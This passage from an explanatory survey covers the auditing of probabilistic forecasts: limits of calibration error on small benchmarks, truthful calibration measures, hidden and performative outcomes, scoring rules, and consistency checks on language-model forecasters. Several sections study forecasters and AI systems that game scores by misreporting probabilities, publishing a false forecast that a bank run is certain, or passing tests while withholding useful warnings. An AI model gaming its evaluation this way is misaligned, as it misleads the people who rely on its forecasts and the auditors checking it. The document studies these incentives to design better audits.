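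That is a useful warning about small benchmarks, but the exact figures are less reliable. The theorem gives the rate only up to a constant factor, and the floors assume that factor is 1. The value of L is also uncertain. Wang's 95% interval for Llama runs from 1.13 to 3.02, and for another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the paper gives 2.45 in one place and 5 in another. The auditor cannot confirm any limit on L from the file, for the same reason they could not confirm smoothness across patients. The proof that no method does better also assumes that many confidences lie near the model's accuracy, which is 0.84 here, but Llama's confidence was above 0.99 on 77% of the questions.

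More importantly, the worst case is a model that is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, switching many times. In Wang's simulations, the error approached the cube-root rate only as the number of switches grew. Llama seems to be overconfident almost everywhere. Its average confidence was 0.96 and its accuracy 0.84, a difference of 0.12, and its measured ECE was 0.118. If the gap has the same sign at every level, the ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy, which the auditor can estimate about as precisely as accuracy alone. Wang's own interval for Llama's ECE, from 0.113 to 0.124, is much narrower than the floor. (It reflects only sampling error, and would not reveal cancellation within bins.)

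Wang also mistakenly applies the calibration floor to accuracy, and so classes 77% of accuracy comparisons between three models on individual MMLU subjects as noise. In professional law, two of the models scored 72% and 68% on 1,534 questions. This difference of 0.04 is below the calibration floor of 0.175 but above the floor of about 0.023 given by Wang's formula for accuracy. When Wang applies the accuracy formula to 64 comparisons between leading models on four benchmarks, only 23% are found to be unverifiable or marginal.

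### Choosing which answers to check

An auditor can do better by choosing which questions to check. Wang proposes using half the questions to find out, at many levels of confidence, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and the other half at levels where the direction is clear. Once the auditor knows the direction, they no longer have to count every gap as positive, so chance errors at different levels can cancel. According to Wang, the error then shrinks as √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. For m = 10,000 questions, an error rate ε of 16% and L = 2.5, the formulas give 0.004, compared with 0.034 when the auditor takes questions as they come. In a test with 2,000 MMLU questions, the errors for three models were between 0.008 and 0.009.

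However, the proof does not establish that the direction can be unclear only over a narrow range of confidences. It relies on L, which limits how fast the gap changes, but a gap that changes slowly can stay close to zero over a wide range. The experiment suggests that the method can work well, but the proof does not show that it always will.

The method also needs many questions at each chosen confidence level. Nobody can write a question knowing that a model will answer it with 83% confidence, so the auditor has to run the model on a large stock of questions and select from them. This makes sense if answers are cheap to collect but expensive to check, for example when a specialist has to mark each one. Even MMLU supplies a limited number of usable questions, because Llama gave a confidence of 0.99 or less on only about 3,200 of them.

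### Limits of ECE and limits of any method

The cube root and the constant L arise because ECE depends on the gap at every exact confidence. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) finds that an auditor can detect miscalibration of this kind only if the true frequency varies smoothly enough with the forecast. Without that smoothness, if no forecast repeats, the argument about the list of fixed outcomes applies again.

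A developer can avoid the difficulty by rounding the program's forecasts to, say, ten values before release. The auditor then has ten frequencies to estimate and needs no assumption about smoothness. Switching to the smooth calibration error also helps. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) reports that the number of outcomes needed to estimate this error to within a margin t grows only as 1/t², so halving the margin takes four times as many outcomes instead of eight. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives a fast algorithm for computing the error, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the number of cases.

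Whichever measure the auditor chooses, no test on T outcomes can reliably distinguish a calibrated predictor from one whose smooth calibration error is much smaller than 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 outcomes. Better models are harder to audit in this respect because their errors are rarer. Suppose a model always states 99.9% confidence but is right only 99.8% of the time, so it errs twice as often as its confidence implies. In 500 questions, the auditor would expect an average of one error instead of 0.5, and would see no errors 37% of the time. Wang finds that miscalibration as large as the error rate becomes detectable only when m × ε reaches about 1, which here means about 1,000 questions.

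Checking calibration within groups takes still more outcomes. Okoroafor proves that, for some collections of groups with VC dimension d, the number of outcomes needed to estimate the multicalibration error to within t grows at least as fast as √d/t². This holds even for an auditor with unlimited computing power who knows how common each description is. Here too, building a predictor can be easier than measuring one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) reports that 1/t² outcomes, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to train a predictor with an ECE of at most t over the whole population.

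### Scores that reward misreporting

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often get a better calibration score by reporting different ones. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities gives the best possible expected score, or close to it. They found that the calibration measures in use, including ECE and smooth calibration error, were far from truthful when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

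Their example uses blocks of three days. Rain on the first day depends on a fair coin, the second day is certain to be dry, and the third is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 300 days, the number of wet days among her 100 forecasts of 0.5 typically differs from 50 by about four, so her ECE is about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 on the first day. If it rains, she says 0.5 again on the dry day, and if it doesn't, she says 0.5 on the wet day. Her forecasts of 0.5 in each block then cover one wet day and one dry day, so her ECE is exactly zero.

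She achieves this by claiming to be unsure about a day whose weather she knows. Her Brier score is worse than the honest forecaster's, at 0.167 compared with 0.083. The problem is not limited to this artificial climate. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that whenever the days are independent and no chance of rain is close to 0 or 1, a strategic forecaster can achieve a much lower smooth calibration error than an honest one over a long enough record.

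To fix this, they compute the smooth calibration error on a random selection of days and average over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster then cannot rely on cancelling an earlier error, because a selection may include only one of the two days. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's score is always within a constant factor of the best strategy's score. However, *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that a low score does not guarantee that people who act on the forecasts lose little by trusting them.

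### Removing the incentive completely

The forecaster has an incentive to misreport even when she must give all her forecasts before seeing any outcome. Suppose two patients have independent chances of survival of 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster knows this. If she reports these numbers, each is compared with a single outcome, and the expected ECE is 4/9. If she says 1/2 for both, the ECE is zero when exactly one patient lives and 1/2 when both live or both die, which happens with probability 4/9. The expected ECE is then 2/9, half what it is when she reports truthfully.

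Hartline and colleagues show that replacing all the forecasts with their average never worsens the ECE, the smooth calibration error or several other measures, whatever the outcomes. A developer who releases the model with the lowest ECE on a small dataset may therefore favour the one with the least informative forecasts.

Their alternative is the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB). For each cut-off between 0 and 1, the auditor divides the T cases into two bins, those with forecasts below the cut-off and the rest. The auditor then adds up forecast minus outcome in each bin and squares each total. ATB is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all cut-offs. The expected scores for the two patients are as follows.

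| Forecasts | Expected ECE | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 2/3 (the truth) | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.278 | 0.121 |

The forecasts of 0.6 are wrong even on average, but they have a lower expected ECE than the true probabilities. Under ATB, no forecasts have a better expected score than the true probabilities.

If the forecasts are true and the outcomes independent, the expected square of the total error in a bin is the sum of p(1 − p) over its cases, as in Dawid and Vovk's test. Adding the bins together gives the same sum however the cases are divided, so a forecaster cannot gain by changing the division. Binned ECE lacks this property. A version that squares the gaps effectively divides each squared total by the size of its bin, so forecasters can score better by crowding their forecasts into a few large bins. Hartline and colleagues show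 that this version also becomes truthful if every bin contains the same number of cases.

The expected ATB of any set of forecasts is the score they would get against the true probabilities, plus a chance term that does not depend on the forecasts. For the two patients, the chance term is (2/9 + 2/9)/4 = 0.111, and forecasting 0.6 for both adds (1.2 − 1)²/4 = 0.01. On average, ATB therefore ranks predictors by their true miscalibration, even in a small file.

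The guarantee requires independent outcomes, so it can fail for the drug that cures either everybody or nobody. It also doesn't cover forecasters who see earlier outcomes before making later forecasts. Hartline and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a perfectly truthful measure of calibration exists for that setting.

ATB also gives the forecaster no reason to share everything she knows. All calibrated forecasts have the same expected score, so she can expect to do just as well by saying 1/2 for both patients. The Brier score does penalise this, because its expected value is 0.25 when she says 1/2 for both and 0.222 when she gives the true probabilities. But it cannot replace a measure of calibration, since predictor A was perfectly calibrated and still scored 0.21.

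## Outcomes that the forecast changes or hides, 2017 to 2026

The calibration measures in the previous section assume that the auditor eventually sees every outcome and that the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. Both assumptions can fail once people act on a forecast. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. A newspaper's prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading readers to withdraw their money.

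### Defendants whom the judge never released

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem of hidden outcomes. In their example, the record shows whether defendants missed their court dates only for those a judge released on bail, and judges don't choose whom to release at random.

Suppose a program gives 500 defendants a 40% probability of missing their court date. Judges release 300 of them, and 120 of those fail to appear, so the forecast matches the observed frequency. But the other 200 stayed in jail. The frequency for the whole group could be anywhere from 24% (120/500), if those 200 would all have appeared, to 64% (320/500), if none would have, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

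Hidden outcomes can even prevent an auditor from ranking two predictors. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which the auditor knows the outcomes for only a quarter of the population, and the event happened in half of those cases. One predictor always predicts that the event will happen, and the other that it won't. Depending on the hidden outcomes, either predictor could be wrong 12.5% of the time and the other 87.5%.

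The auditor can get a single figure by assuming that judges decide only from the record, apart from chance. Jailed defendants, if released, would then have missed court as often as released defendants with the same record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that earlier methods relied on this assumption, which is hard to believe of a judge who has seen the defendant in person. These methods also require every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), that is rarely reasonable, because people whom every judge would jail never appear among the known outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under both assumptions, but only ranges if judges know more than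 the record contains.

Mansouri's method allows something in between. The auditor chooses a limit, Γ, on the factor by which the odds of the event can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same description. Among the released defendants, the odds of missing court are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. With Γ = 2, the odds for jailed defendants lie between 1/3 and 4/3, or probabilities between 25% and 57%. The frequency for all 500 is then between 34% and 47%. The auditor can't determine Γ from the outcomes in the file, so an audit using this method should report the chosen value with the range.

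Sometimes an outcome exists but is missing from the file, for example when a patient received later care at another hospital. Mansouri shows how to choose which missing outcomes to look up first, based on how much each would reduce the uncertainty per unit of cost. Mansouri tested this on loans by hiding known repayment outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. The method doesn't help with jailed defendants, because there is no outcome to look up.

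### Learning from different decision-makers

Differences between judges can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%. In the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the auditor starts with the defendants whom the lenient judge released and removes those the program rates riskiest until 70% of the original caseload remains. The auditor then counts how many of the remaining defendants missed court and compares that number with the strict judge's. The comparison assumes that the program would also have jailed the 10% whom the lenient judge jailed, and it cannot show what would happen if the program released more than 90%.

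A randomised trial can also show whether an AI system's advice changes how many people officials wrongly refuse. D'Amour (2025) explains this result by Ben-Michael and colleagues in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants are randomly assigned to officers without advice, who approve 600, of whom 540 repay. Another 1,000 are assigned to officers with advice, who approve 650, of whom 600 repay. Because the assignment is random, both groups contain about the same number of applicants who would repay, so the officers with advice wrongly refuse about 60 fewer of them. Nobody knows how many either group of officers wrongly refused in total.

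For an AI system that would decide alone, the trial gives only a range of possible outcomes. If the system would approve 100 applicants whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might default. D'Amour explains that combining the outcomes from both groups of officers gives a narrower range than either group's outcomes alone.

### A forecast that makes itself true

In medicine, an auditor may see every patient's outcome and still not learn how patients would have fared with a treatment they weren't offered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose the model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant less than a 10% chance of survival, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO. More of them may then die, which would make the forecast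 look right. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of these patients, nobody would notice.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In one of its examples, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects him to default, and the higher interest makes him more likely to default.

Suppose depositors panic when the published forecast gives a bank at least a one-half probability of failure. The bank then fails with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A forecaster who says 0.9 about 1,000 such banks will see about 900 fail, and one who says 0.1 will see about 100 fail. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09. Once published, each forecast is also the correct probability for that bank, so no distinguisher can refute it.

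The record of the forecaster who says 0.9 looks the same as a record of 1,000 banks that each had a 90% chance of failing whatever anyone said. An auditor cannot tell from it that a different forecast would have led to 800 fewer failures. A calibrated record is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to act on a model's forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes the medical version of this problem.

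### A warning that makes itself false

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without intensive care and a 10% chance with it, and doctors provide the care whenever the forecast probability of death is at least one half. If the program outputs 0.9 for 1,000 such patients, about 100 will die. If it outputs 0.1, about 900 will die. Any forecast will differ from the resulting death rate by at least 0.4. An auditor who looked only at calibration would reject the program that output 0.9, although the care it prompted saved about 800 lives.

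Doctors who act on a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which is an old problem in forecasting. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that *self-consistent* forecasts, meaning forecasts that are right once published, exist if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If doctors gave gradually more care as the forecast p rose, so that the probability of death was 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 0.5 would be self-consistent. The doctors' threshold instead makes the probability of death jump, so no forecast is self-consistent.

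Retraining on recent outcomes doesn't necessarily help. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if outcomes depend only weakly on the model and the measure of error is well behaved, repeated retraining leads to a *performatively stable* model, one that best fits the outcomes it produces. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In the intensive-care example, when the model predicts a 0.9 probability of death, 10% of patients die, so after retraining it predicts 0.1. The doctors then withhold care, 90% die, and the next version predicts 0.9 again.

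Perdomo shows that a program can still satisfy an auditor by randomising its forecasts. For each patient, it could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.499. Those given 0.5 receive care and 10% of them die, while 90% of the others die. Overall, half the patients die, which matches the average forecast almost exactly. An auditor would notice the problem only by treating 0.5 and 0.499 as different forecasts, and the smooth calibration error barely distinguishes them. But if the program always forecast 0.9, only 10% of patients would die.

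Perdomo proves that a developer can find a randomised predictor that passes any finite list of tests, as long as the tests respond gradually to the forecast. This holds however abruptly outcomes respond to it. In his example, such a predictor has an expected squared error of about 1/4, the worst possible in that setting, while always forecasting 0 would have given 0.01. He concludes that passing the tests is not enough to make a predictor good. The intensive-care example supports this more strongly, because the program there passes by withholding useful warnings.

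### Scores that favour a false forecast

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank example without a sudden threshold. If an AI system publishes a probability p of a bank run, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

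The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but none of them has the best expected Brier score.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A system that optimises only its score will forecast that a run is certain. This forecast is false, and it makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would. Misstating the probability can improve the score because the penalty is the square of the error, so a small misstatement adds very little to it. Lowering an honest forecast of 0.1 to 0.09 reduces the actual probability to about 0.096. The error adds only 0.00004 to the expected penalty, while the outcome becomes easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by about 0.003.

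Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the best report as close to honest as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes under these rules vary so much that an expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. When several forecasts are self-consistent, these rules still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee nearly honest reports. *Scoring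 Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a more specific model that includes audits.

A developer can also change what the system optimises. Training can treat the outcome probabilities as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then repeat the process with the new probabilities. This can produce a self-consistent forecast without favouring the one that scores best. (The Scientist AI proposal similarly aims for a predictor that is indifferent to the effects of its answers.) The forecast that training reaches may still depend on its arbitrary starting point, which could therefore affect whether the bank fails.

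### A forecast for each possible decision

The program in the intensive-care example could avoid contradicting itself by giving two forecasts, a 0.9 probability of death without intensive care and 0.1 with it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that such forecasts can be correct even after publication if they affect the outcome only through the decision. But each patient either receives intensive care or doesn't, so the outcome under the other decision stays hidden, and the auditor can check only one of the two forecasts for that patient.

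When forecasts determine decisions, a forecaster can improve its score by misreporting a probability. In a medical adaptation of an example from Boeken and colleagues, 50% of patients survive with treatment A and 25% with treatment B, and the hospital uses the treatment with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so the hospital uses A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 0.2 for A, the hospital uses B and the expected score improves to 0.1875. Half as many patients survive, but the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated because the record shows a forecast of 0.25 and a survival rate of 25%.

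Paying the forecaster according to how many patients survive would remove the incentive to steer the hospital towards B. But it would not ensure that the stated probabilities are right, because any pair of forecasts that ranks A above B leads to the same decision and the same payment.

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, extend outcome indistinguishability to predictors that give a probability for every case and every possible decision. They assume that a decision can change a person's outcome but not her description. The auditor chooses a set of decision rules h, such as "treat everyone over 60", and a set of losses ℓ, which can measure forecasting errors or simply count deaths. For every combination, the predictor must satisfy

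E[ ℓ(x, h(x), y) ] ≈ E[ ℓ(x, h(x), ỹ) ],

where y is the real outcome when people follow the rule, and ỹ is drawn using the predictor's probability for that decision. A second condition requires the same match for the rules that the predictor itself recommends. Together, these conditions guarantee that, for each loss in the set, the recommended rule does about as well as the best rule the auditor chose.

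An adapted version of their example shows that a calibrated predictor can fail the tests. There are two equally common types of patient and two drugs. Patients have an 80% chance of survival with the drug that suits their type and 20% with the other. The predictor gives every patient a 50% chance with either drug. If doctors assign the drugs at random, it is calibrated overall, for each type of patient and for each drug. But if doctors give each type the drug that suits it, 80% of real patients survive, compared with 50% in the simulation, so the predictor fails.

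### What random decisions and sealed forecasts cost

To run this test on existing records, the auditor needs a trial that assigned the drugs at random. In a trial of two drugs with 1,000 patients, about 500 will have received the drug the rule would have given them, and the auditor can use their outcomes to estimate what the rule would achieve. With ten drugs, the auditor could use only about 100 patients to test each rule.

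If decisions are random, an auditor can also score the forecasts for each decision fairly. Suppose the hospital gives 90% of patients the treatment with the higher forecast and the rest the other one. Boeken and colleagues describe a method, due to Chen and colleagues, in which the auditor divides each patient's score by the probability that she would receive the treatment she got. The two treatments then count equally, whichever the hospital prefers. The honest forecaster expects a total of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, and the one who says 0.2 for A expects 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275, so lying no longer improves the expected score. However, 100 of every 1,000 patients receive the worse treatment, and about 25 more of them die as a result. Giving that treatment to a smaller share of patients would cause fewer deaths but leave fewer outcomes with which to check its forecast.

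If the hospital cannot randomise, the auditor might look for patients whose doctors treated them despite a bleak forecast. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large datasets may make it possible to identify such cases and to give less weight to outcomes that a forecast influenced. This approach leaves less data, and the doctors' reasons for making an exception may also have affected survival.

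Keeping forecasts secret until the outcomes are known restores the conditions that the earlier tests require. The auditor can then check calibration or run distinguishers, but the results apply only to a world in which nobody acts on the forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a similar idea for AI systems, among other remedies: having them predict what would happen in situations that their answers cannot influence.

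A hospital might seal a randomly chosen tenth of its forecasts, so that doctors never see them, and score only those. If the program has no information about which ones will be sealed, it scores best by giving the probability of death without a warning, which is 0.9 for the intensive-care patients. Doctors still see the other forecasts and give those patients the care they need. But for 100 of every 1,000 patients, the doctors get no warning, and about 90 of those patients die, compared with 10 if the doctors had seen the forecasts. No hospital could justify that once it had good reason to believe the warnings worked. Sealing forecasts is much easier to defend before a program comes into use, when patients receive their usual care anyway.

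## Checking probabilities before outcomes arrive, 2023 to 2026

An auditor who asks an AI system about 2040 must wait years for the outcomes, and nobody will ever learn whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. The auditor can still ask the system several related questions and compare its answers. If the answers together violate the laws of probability, at least one of them is wrong, whatever happens later.

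### Bets that win in every case

Suppose a system gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election. At most one can win, so the true probabilities add up to at most 100%. At least one forecast is therefore too high by ten percentage points or more, although we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

A bettor could exploit this contradiction by treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor sells the system one ticket on each party at those prices and collects $1.20.

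| Winner | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | $1.20 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Republicans | $1.20 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Anyone else | $1.20 | $0 | $1.20 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the stated prices that loses money for the forecaster in every case. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite list of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. If all the probabilities come from one distribution, every ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution, so no set of bets can make the forecaster lose in every case. If no distribution fits them all, then under any distribution at least one ticket has the wrong price, and a bettor who knew the distribution could profit on average. By the minimax theorem, the bettor then has a single set of bets that profits on average under every distribution, and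 so profits in every case.

Doubling the stakes doubles the profit from a Dutch book, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes limiting the total stake to one ticket and measuring incoherence by the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. In the example, the bettor sells half a ticket on each party and is sure of $0.10. This matches the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, which is to lower both by 10 percentage points, to 50%. The best bets can be found by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, no further check of the same answers can find a contradiction.

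### The first tests of language models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using contradictions between a system's answers to find errors when people cannot judge the answers themselves. For example, a model contradicts itself if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of surviving the group stage. They asked two OpenAI models 380 questions about the future, in 1,220 variants, and counted strong violations of four consistency rules.

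| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A strong violation is a gap of more than 20 percentage points in the first two rows, and a difference of more than 0.04 between the two products in the last row. The high figures in the last row partly reflect this stricter threshold. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times in the same words, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded it.

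They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%, so reducing one kind of contradiction evidently doesn't make a model coherent in general.

The same approach works for decisions with hidden outcomes. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell that this is a mistake without knowing what the suspects would have done on release.

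These checks can mislead when a forecast affects its own outcome. In the earlier example of a bank run, a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be correct once published. If two copies of a system gave different answers, they would contradict each other, though either answer could be right if it alone were published.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistency today predicts accuracy later. They extended the list to ten rules and measured violations with a different bet. An arbitrageur replaces the forecasts with corrected ones and earns the improvement in their logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The size of a violation is the largest improvement the arbitrageur can guarantee whatever the outcome.

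Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. Changing these to about 0.45 and 0.55 improves the total score by about 0.01 whether or not the event happens, and Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed improvement of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off by 0.1, but adjusting them can guarantee an improvement of about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1 because a small change in a forecast there can change its score a lot.

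Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All of them had known answers by the end of August 2024, after every model's training data ended. Each forecaster answered up to 5,000 sets of related questions. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. With a second measure of violations, based on how far the answers differed from what random sampling would produce, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

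Those figures are encouraging, but they come from only 12 to 14 forecasters on each set. They may also reflect general ability, since a model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The correlations varied widely between rules. One rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites, while the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions.

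Part of the connection between incoherence and error follows from how the Brier score is calculated. If a system gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning and one of them wins, its squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Forecasts of 50% each would have totaled 0.50. If neither party wins, the totals are 0.72 and 0.50. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total Brier score whatever the outcome.

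Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model more coherent makes it more accurate by correcting GPT-4o-mini's answer to each question with its answers to related ones. The corrected answers were more consistent under the rules used for the correction, but not reliably under other rules, and they were not reliably more accurate. The guarantee of improvement applies to the total score over all the related questions, not to the one the user asked. For example, if the Democrats really have a 60% chance, lowering the forecast for them to 50% makes it worse, and all the benefit comes from correcting the forecast for the Republicans.

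Rewarding consistency in training is risky because a model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency rules. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that others can compare forecasters now and later find out whether the more consistent ones were more accurate.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Testing rules one at a time can miss contradictions that involve more questions than any single rule covers. If a system gives 40% to each of three mutually exclusive events, a rule that checks two events at a time finds an acceptable total of 80%, even though all three add up to 120%. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) avoid this by searching for the best bets over a whole set of answers at once.

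They divided a stock's next daily return into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges except none and all four, 14 questions in total. They asked the model each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. In one example, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor who spreads one unit of stake over the three can guarantee a profit of about 0.011.

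The study covers 15 models, 100 stock-date pairs, and 365,100 answers. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making a set of 14 forecasts from Mistral Small 3.2 coherent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

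That correlation is probably weak evidence about knowledge of the stock market. If returns follow a bell curve, someone who states the same correct base rates every day scores about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The next day's return was nearly unpredictable, so the models with worse scores probably strayed from sensible base rates, which a model can do by giving incoherent probabilities.

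The way an auditor asks questions greatly affects how coherent a model's probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to the questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of these notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The worst notes increased incoherence about tenfold, and one of the largest effects came from a note in which the user's gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. If every answer moves towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%. The incoherence almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions together, so an auditor who asks everything at once may find much less incoherence than users who ask separately. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five attempts.

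The method needs no outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar also applied it to single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for the next day.

### When there are too many cases to list

The stock questions have only four possible cases, one for each range. But 30 unrelated yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways, and the standard method needs one unknown for each combination. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) sets up the problem this way for conditional probabilities. In its small example, B has a probability of 0.5, A has a probability of 0.5 if B happens, and A has an overall probability of 0.1. These are inconsistent because the first two imply a 0.25 probability that A and B both happen, which is higher than the overall probability of A.

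A system can sometimes prove that its probabilities are coherent more easily than an auditor can determine this alone. If n probabilities are coherent, some distribution over at most n + 1 of the possible cases produces them. If the system supplied this distribution, the auditor could check it quickly, as long as the auditor could confirm that each case is logically possible. Without such help, no known fast method works for every set of events. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) examines whether verification is possible in polynomial time when a predictor answers many conditional questions. The problem matters for proposals that base an AI system's safety on its honest predictions of unwanted events.

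### Coherent and wrong about everyone

Passing a coherence check perfectly does not show that forecasts are accurate. In the hospital file, 700 of 1,000 patients lived. A predictor that gave those 700 a 0% chance of living and the other 300 a 100% chance would be wrong about every patient, and its ECE would be 1, the worst possible score. Its answers would still be perfectly coherent if each patient's probabilities of living and dying added up to 100%.

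Wang proves that no method can reliably measure calibration error without outcomes. The proof compares two worlds in which the auditor sees the same cases and forecasts, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 in one and δ in the other. The auditor's estimate is the same in both, so it must be wrong by at least δ/2 in one of them.

Predictor A, for example, gives every patient a 70% chance of living. Its ECE is 0 if 70% of them live and 0.7 if none do. Without outcomes, any estimate of the ECE is off by at least 0.35 in one of these cases. Asking the predictor to repeat or explain its answers doesn't help, because it would respond identically in both.

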